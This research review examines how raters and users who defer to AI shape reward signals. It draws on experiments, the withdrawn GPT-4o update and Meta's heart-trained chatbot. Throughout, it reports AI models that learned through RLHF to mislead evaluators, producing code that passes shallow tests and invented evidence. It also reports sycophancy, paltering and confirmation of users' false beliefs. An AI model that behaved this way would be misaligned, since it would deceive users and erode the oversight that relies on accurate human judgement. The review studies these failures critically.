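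People who used AI at least weekly moderated their decisions more than less frequent users did (p = 0.02), which is the finding most relevant to heavy deferrers. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as reassurance that heavy users are not especially vulnerable to sycophancy. The result is reassuring about polarisation, but we would also see it if heavy users simply deferred more. The assistant's advice pulled people towards the middle on average, so anyone who gave it more weight would end up nearer the middle. If the advice had been bad, giving it more weight would have done more damage.

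People who understood a task less well may also have been moved more. The moderating effect was 0.36 standard deviations when someone had made a mistake on the questions testing their understanding of the task, compared with 0.19 otherwise. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and people who have misunderstood a task have more to gain from advice. The advice contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether frequent users or confused ones would have caught any.

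### People who find the task hard

People might also turn to AI because they are struggling. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people in groups of three trade coloured chips for money. Over three games, each player could use an AI that suggested moves, one that commented on the player's own plan, or one that acted for the player. Afterwards, 79% said they would want one of these AIs if they played again, most often the one that suggested moves.

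Players who wanted an AI mode reported more mental effort than those who wanted none (3.39 versus 2.71 on a five-point scale), and players who reported more effort earned slightly less. Zhu and colleagues infer that players who found the game demanding were more likely to seek AI and less likely to do well alone. This would link weak performance to AI use, much as in the worry about feedback.

Players rated their effort after the games, so another possible explanation is that using the AI was itself tiring. The AI took over ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, and players then had to read its advice and decide what to do with it. The link between effort and earnings was also small. One extra point of effort went with a loss of about 0.012, on a scale where players without AI averaged 0.18.

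The players who wanted no AI had reported the least confidence before the games, averaging 3.63 out of 5, while each group that preferred an AI mode averaged 4.00 or more. Trust predicted use more clearly. Players who trusted AI more beforehand used it more in every mode, with a correlation of about 0.25. This agrees with Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where frequent users trusted AI more but scored no lower on intelligence.

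### Whether heavy users start out weaker or become so

Suppose a developer finds that heavy users miss 70% of errors and light users miss 50%. Heavy users may have been worse at checking from the start and turned to AI for that reason (selection), or using AI may have made them worse (causation). A one-time survey would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. With selection, the developer can recruit better checkers and expect them to stay good. But if AI use worsens checking, those recruits will get worse too, and the developer will have to keep retesting them.

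The best evidence that using a chatbot leads people to use it more comes from another experiment by Yu and colleagues, with 592 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with a chatbot and others to do them alone, then gave everyone two easy tasks with the chatbot as an option. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone did not reduce later use compared with a third group, which had started with a personality questionnaire, so the difference came from the earlier chatbot use.

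Experience with the chatbot also made people worse at judging when it was worth using. Those who had used it were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, even though people who chose AI for these tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't.

Random assignment makes this good evidence of causation, but only for what happened minutes later in the same session. Yu and colleagues accept that people may simply have carried on as they began. If the effect does last, small initial differences in willingness to use AI could grow over time, and a minority of heavy users would supply an increasing share of the feedback. The experiment provides no evidence on whether those users would also get worse at catching errors.

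### Loss of skill among colonoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI use erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. On days without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced.

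This skill matters for oversight because the AI gives no sign when it overlooks a growth, so a doctor can catch the error only by finding the growth unaided.

The comparison was not randomised, though, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may find less, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

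The results on days with AI also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% when they had worked without AI before. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else was lowering detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it. The second seems at least as plausible, given how much the caseload changed. Doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

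Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They distinguish automation bias, a momentary lapse, from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and give their attention to something else. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials.

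*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for skill loss in a newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

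| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

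The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would not protect an AI developer's reviewers, who keep using AI while they review it. The Norwegian result is also uncertain. For experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a lasting fall of roughly five percentage points. And since the AI didn't help those doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

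### Whether frequent use teaches people to spot errors

Practice with AI could also make people better at checking it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a reassuring signal. As Pedersen and colleagues summarise it, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after the tool was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding growths improved faster, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. If the AI caused this, it widened the gap between strong and weak checkers. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also improve with three years of ordinary practice.

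Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, also report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. But they compared only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning the training at random. Both studies measured how well doctors find growths, which would help them notice what an AI has missed, but neither tested how doctors respond when the AI marks something harmless.

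With chatbots, the evidence of learning is mixed. Quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' study became better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed. Players in Zhu and colleagues' study relied less on AI over time when deciding whether to accept a trade, but not when proposing one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the effect of the advice showed no trend over ten tasks. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study became worse at judging how much time AI saved.

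Feedback may explain much of the difference. The quiz teams learned the right answers as they played, and players in the trading game saw whether their trades succeeded. If so, frequent use should teach people about the errors they discover but very little about the rest. A programmer finds out that a chatbot's code is wrong when it fails to run. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines every week may never find out which answers were wrong, and could trust it more after each answer that seems to have done no harm.

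## Experiments with the people who rate AI answers for training

A developer can test its paid raters before they start and dismiss the careless ones, which is much harder with ordinary users. But even well-chosen raters may struggle with a model whose training rewards it for winning their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after such training. The experiment had four steps:

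1. The researchers took two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.
2. They trained both with a stand-in for human approval. For the reading questions they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.
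3. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and collected answers from the model before and after training.
4. They paid 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python to judge whether the answers were right, without telling them which version had produced each one. Readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Correct judgements earned more money.

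| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

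In programming, the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and the rate of mistaken judgements by 14.4. The share of correct programs hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The raters' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, must therefore have fallen, so they did not simply become more lenient.

Wen and colleagues' examples suggest why. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the kind of tests raters tend to try. One such program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

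### Whether careless raters explain the result

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people didn't produce the result either, since 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes judging the model's answers after its training than before.

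Wen and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker raters, which they list as a limitation. Before the experiment began, they hired 45 raters, gave them a trial run and dropped ten for low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. Missed errors therefore rose even among people who had passed a screen against heavy deferring. Screening of this kind evidently isn't enough to prevent the rise, but we can't tell how much worse the rejected raters would have done.

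### A flaw in the training set-up

The measurements of human judgement remain valid, but there is now good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would produce such misleading models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages given to the reading model from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

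They then switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the missing text and partly on the older model or how it answered.

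Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the other reward model for reading. In programming, the original study's code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. In a forum version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, the original team argues that such cuts are common in practice and that it withheld the reading passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text.

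That reply suggests a more useful reading of the experiment, in which a reward model that isn't given the passage resembles a rater who never opens it. The experiment then shows roughly what might happen if all of a developer's raters judged answers by how they sounded. Wen and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme by rewarding models only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased far less. Real pools of raters fall somewhere in between, and the experiment doesn't show how many uncritical raters it takes to cause trouble.

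*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also examined what people did after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace task. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) led to similarly poor decisions. After RLHF, paltering did more harm, while vague wording misled people less. Paltering is particularly hard for raters to catch, because checking each statement will reveal nothing false.

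### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

Ratings are better evidence if raters know what they chose and why. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and were asked to explain some of their choices on the next screen. For four of the pairs, that screen showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Workers objected only 9% of the time. One worker had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by linking Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

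Wu swapped the answers after workers had chosen, which real rating systems don't normally do, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. Nine workers also noticed the swap but didn't mention it until a later questionnaire. But noticing an error doesn't help a developer unless the rater reports it.

To see how bad ratings affect training, Wu took about 160,000 existing comparisons, reversed a random share of them and trained reward models on the result. With 10% reversed, a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward margin, the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the comparisons were reversed in a small model and about 33% in a larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of signal.

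It also mattered which comparisons were wrong. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a concern if heavy deferrers err mainly when a false answer looks almost as good as a true one. But no real group of raters would get every close comparison backwards, and Wu did not train anything on the 50 workers' own ratings.

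### Inconsistent raters and lenient ratings

Raters can also contradict themselves even when nobody tricks them. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two public datasets. In one, a person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the AI's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were, and one of them gave a score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

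For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's scores

A value of 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. People with higher values rated content as less harmful (r = −0.65). The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half.

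This could matter for safety training, where a few lenient raters can decide whether a request counts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes among five raters and report that filtering out the inconsistent ones changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their more detailed account, using only the consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the inconsistent ones changed 11. These add up to 28 of the dataset's 150 requests, or about 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines them. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

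It is also doubtful whether the less consistent raters were worse. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. For example, a rater might give 10 to a question about which household items to keep away from a person at risk of self-harm, and 95 to a request that encourages self-harm. That rater would look less consistent than one who gave 95 to everything that mentions self-harm, perhaps without reading past the first line. The correlation may therefore arise partly because stricter raters make fewer distinctions. PluriHarms has no correct answers against which to check this.

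A developer couldn't easily pick out the inconsistent raters in advance either, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained little of the inconsistency. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the remaining variation and differences between themes for about half (calculated from the variances they report). This suggests that raters don't divide simply into good and bad, since the same person may be steady on one subject and erratic on another. But none of the measures tested how well people catch errors, so some raters may still be consistently better at it than others. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would produce a better reward model.

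### Tired or distressed raters who agree with each other

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree. This can fail when the same conditions affect all the raters, because agreement can rise as the ratings get worse. Suppose two rested raters each independently catch 60% of wrong answers. They will give the same verdict on 52% of the wrong answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If each catches only 20% at the end of a long shift, they will agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8).

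Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar argument about raters under sustained psychological strain, who they suggest would come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. Raters may bring this strain from content moderation, where people screen violent or abusive posts, or develop it while rating conversations about self-harm and abuse. Those who work for the same contractor may also share long hours, poor support and exposure to disturbing material. If their preferences all shifted the same way, comparing the raters with one another would not reveal the shift.

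Nobody has yet measured the effect this argument predicts. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is little direct evidence from people who rate AI answers. Their numbers are illustrative. For example, a shift in preference from 50% to 53% changes the difference in reward by about 0.12. Under the exponential weighting that Shapira and colleagues analyse, this small change would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.3 if β, the strength of optimisation, were 10.

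The hypothesis can be tested, though mostly by developers and their contractors. With records of who rated what and when, they could check whether raters' preferences change during a shift or after distressing material. If ratings stayed stable after controlling for topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would look much weaker.

### Raters who see an AI's suggestion first

Researchers have directly measured one shared influence on raters by showing them the same AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used conversations about health and vaccination in New York, and workers chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and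 a label counted if at least three chose it.

| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions did not save workers any time, although workers who saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. These workers felt more confident, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers did. They also agreed with each other more, so a developer using agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the assisted labels.

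The suggestions changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With suggestions, workers found 19. The extra 15 weren't necessarily mistakes, since the task calls for interpretation and some workers may have accepted a reasonable label they had overlooked.

The labels were a poor test of the AI either way. Measured against the majority's labels on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 when people worked unaided and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. Anyone who used the assisted labels to evaluate GPT-4 would have credited it with an improvement that came entirely from changes in the raters' labels.

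Workers got about 12% of the questions that checked their understanding wrong, and AI suggestions made no significant difference. Schroeder and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring. But these questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed, so they were probably easy for GPT-4 too, and a worker could pass by copying a correct suggestion. To detect copying, a developer would need check questions that the AI gets wrong. Beck and colleagues' emissions tables, which contained planted errors, were closer to that kind of test.

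### Raters who hand the job to an AI

A rater could also ask a chatbot for the verdict and submit it. Wen and colleagues found this problem while training students to judge programs. They dropped 10 of the 20 students they had hired, some for carelessness and others for cheating, which included submitting evaluations that read like ChatGPT's. They also blocked copying from the rating page so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. They don't report how many students cheated, so we can't tell from this case how common the practice is, but it shows that delegation can occur even in a small group whose work researchers inspect closely.

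Delegating to an AI doesn't necessarily make ratings less accurate. The survey *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best human ratings can improve them further. A weak rater who secretly used a strong AI might therefore submit better ratings. But the developer would be paying for a human check and getting another AI's opinion, which may contain the same errors as the answer under review.

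The chatbot may even repeat the rater's own view. Wu asked AI models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. Many of these models are now old, and newer ones may switch less often. With models like these, a rater who mentioned a preference while asking for help could easily mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation.

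### The measurement that is still missing

None of these studies directly tested the worry about heavy deferrers. To do that, researchers would need to measure three things in the same raters: how readily they follow AI, how well they catch its errors, and what a reward model learns from their ratings.

| Study | Deferring | Catching errors | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Removed blind agreers beforehand | Measured | Learned from other people's judgements |
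| Wu | Measured only whether workers accepted swapped choices | Not measured | Learned from labels reversed at random or by margin |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Measured as agreement with suggestions | No right answers to compare with | None |
| Beck and colleagues | Measured attitudes to AI | Measured | None |

One obstacle to comparing heavy deferrers with other raters is the time it would take. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models for reading on 8,525 judgements. At three minutes per judgement, a group of raters would need about 426 hours to produce that many. Two groups would need about 850 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

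A cheaper approach would be to measure how often each group misses errors and rejects right answers, then introduce mistakes at those rates into existing ratings, much as Wu did with random mistakes. Researchers would have to match the kinds of mistake as well as their number, since Wu found that errors on close comparisons do far more damage. They would also have to repeat the measurements as the model changed, because a miss rate measured on one version may be badly out of date for the next. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers approved about 30% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained with RLHF and 48% afterwards.

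## Records from deployed systems: what user ratings reward

Companies that run large chatbots collect ratings from ordinary users all the time, and three of them have published some of what those ratings reward. Anthropic's researchers studied Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave users misinformed or acting against their own values. They graded three risks:

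- Distorted beliefs: the assistant confirms something false or unfounded, such as a user's idea that a government agency is following them.
- Distorted values: the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, for instance whether a partner is a bad person.
- Distorted actions: the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to that partner, and appears to send the text unchanged.

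The grades identify conversations in which deferring could go badly. Deferring is not itself a harm in this scheme, since people can sensibly defer to a good adviser.

Claude models graded the conversations on four levels, from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of their grades fell within one level of a human reader's. This is a loose standard for results that count only moderate and severe cases, because a one-level error from mild to moderate changes whether a conversation counts.

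Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, the most common use.

### Thumbs up for conversations that may mislead

Sharma and colleagues also graded over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

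A natural explanation for this contrast is that users penalize only the harm they notice. Someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it. But the grading method probably also accounts for part of the contrast. The signs of an adopted false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while those of a distorted action included regretful ones such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users will tend to press thumbs up after thanking the assistant and thumbs down after blaming it.

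The finding about risk depends less on such remarks, but it has other weaknesses. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the severe cases often lasted dozens of exchanges. Someone who stays that long is probably enjoying the conversation, and may be rating a useful answer elsewhere in it. We also don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people rate chats about relationships higher than chats about code.

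The study provides little evidence about heavy deferrers because the researchers didn't measure users' ability to spot errors. They examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether a few people supplied many of the ratings, or whether the people who approved misleading answers were generally bad at spotting errors. Estimating the selection effect requires both the number of ratings each user leaves and the share of errors that user misses.

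The closest thing to a measure of deference is what the researchers call authority projection, in which a user places the AI's judgement above their own ("you know better than me"). Conversations with more authority projection more often carried a risk of distortion, and that risk more often seemed to have turned into harm. However, the same model graded all of these from the same transcript, so one submissive message could have raised several grades at once.

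### How better models change the mix of feedback

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued for months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. For example, users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

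They also suggest that better models give people fewer plain failures to complain about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 1,000 ratings a day. Of these, 500 are complaints about plain failures, such as code that doesn't run, and 50 concern conversations that may mislead the user. If a better model prevents 400 of the complaints, the share of ratings that concern these risky conversations rises from 5% to 8.3% (50 of 600), even though no user has become more gullible.

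As models improve, the complaints that disappear would mostly be about errors that users could see. A larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that users can't check, and so approve. If this is right, ratings become a worse guide to errors, even if every user judges as well as before. Developers could test this by tracking what thumbs-down ratings are about from one model to the next.

### A preference model that did not follow the ratings

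To see whether training would encourage distorting answers, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers:

1. A Claude model wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a distorting answer.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 possible replies to each.
3. The researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest, first from a few candidates and then from more.
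4. Another Claude model judged whether the chosen replies were distorting.

The share of distorting replies hardly changed as the number of candidates grew. It would have risen if the preference model had favoured such replies and fallen if it had discouraged them. So although users gave conversations with distorting replies more thumbs up, this preference model did not create a clear incentive to produce them.

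A flat average can hide opposite effects, though. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, stronger optimisation made agreement with users' mistakes more common on some prompts and rarer on others, and Sharma and colleagues report that their preference model sometimes preferred the distorting reply. Their grader was also inconsistent, sometimes grading two replies with identical advice differently just because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". They warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. But even a fully neutral preference model does not discourage distorting habits the language model already has.

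### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Users' approval probably helped change a model's behaviour at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

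An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose a correcting answer scores 1 point higher than an agreeing one on the main signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correcting answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the agreeing answer wins by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The new version did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version, while some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

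The company monitored the model for two days, partly through user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The company thus used user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the trained model was good. Users who reward flattery in their ratings will probably also like a flattering model in a trial, so the trial was a poor check for flattery. The expert testers were a more independent check because the company had asked them to judge the model's behaviour, not just whether they enjoyed using it.

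It is less clear that heavy deferrers were to blame. OpenAI did not say which users approved of the update, and its trials also look at usage patterns, which include people who never rate anything. If typical users liked the update, representative ratings would have favoured it too. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful, so whether people like flattery may depend on the setting.

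The company's explanation is also tentative. The company calls it an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and describes thumbs ratings as an established part of training. The update may therefore have increased the influence of users' ratings rather than introduced it.

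### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published the results of giving user reactions different weights in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether an answer from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, a reaction users can add by holding a finger on the message.

They chose hearts partly because these predicted whether new users would stay. When a user's rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down, with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay. Hearts were also clearly positive and, at Meta's scale, numerous enough to train on.

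Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. In the training data, every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as an angry one.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a language model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each, and randomly assigned users to one version. The helpfulness scores below come from a separate reward model trained on experts' comparisons.

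| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

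The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but the model's behaviour changed for everyone, including the great majority who never gave a heart. Hearts were most common in particular kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. This is a large-scale selection effect in what people were doing when they reacted, but nobody measured whether those people were worse than others at spotting errors.

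Hearts did little to separate true answers from false ones. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling them apart, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. Users may not be entirely at fault, since they often gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. The predictor was a fairly small language model and may not have known enough to learn from the cases in which users were right.

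### Why Meta stopped short of optimising user signals directly

A later Meta paper is more cautious. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained predictors of several user signals, such as a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes, and concluded that these were unsuitable for direct optimisation. They give four reasons:

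- Users often skip the thumbs up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer.
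- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

These four problems can arise even when users have good judgement. If someone asks whether a cold remedy is safe to take with another medicine, the best reply may be to ask what the remedy contains. A pharmacist could recognise that as a good question and still not bother to rate it. Removing heavy deferrers' feedback would therefore leave all four problems in place. Han and colleagues found that models trained for hearts asked fewer follow-up questions, which is consistent with the first problem.

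Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. On conversations from ordinary users, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a win rate well above the usual range. On conversations from internal testing, the win rate was 43.7%. When real users tried the new version for a week, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had produced answers that scored well without making people engage more. The team then treated win rates above 65% as a warning.

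They still use predicted thumbs up and predicted replies, but only to help choose training examples. The main reward comes from the preferences of trained raters. They aimed for engagement throughout, so these results don't show whether user signals are better or worse at rewarding accuracy. They also observed the four biases in a small study and don't report how large each one was.

### Experienced users of coding agents

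Coding agents write and run software on a user's behalf, and the user can intervene before the work is finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' approval habits change with experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises gradually with use. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. If so, users who approve more would also be overseeing better.

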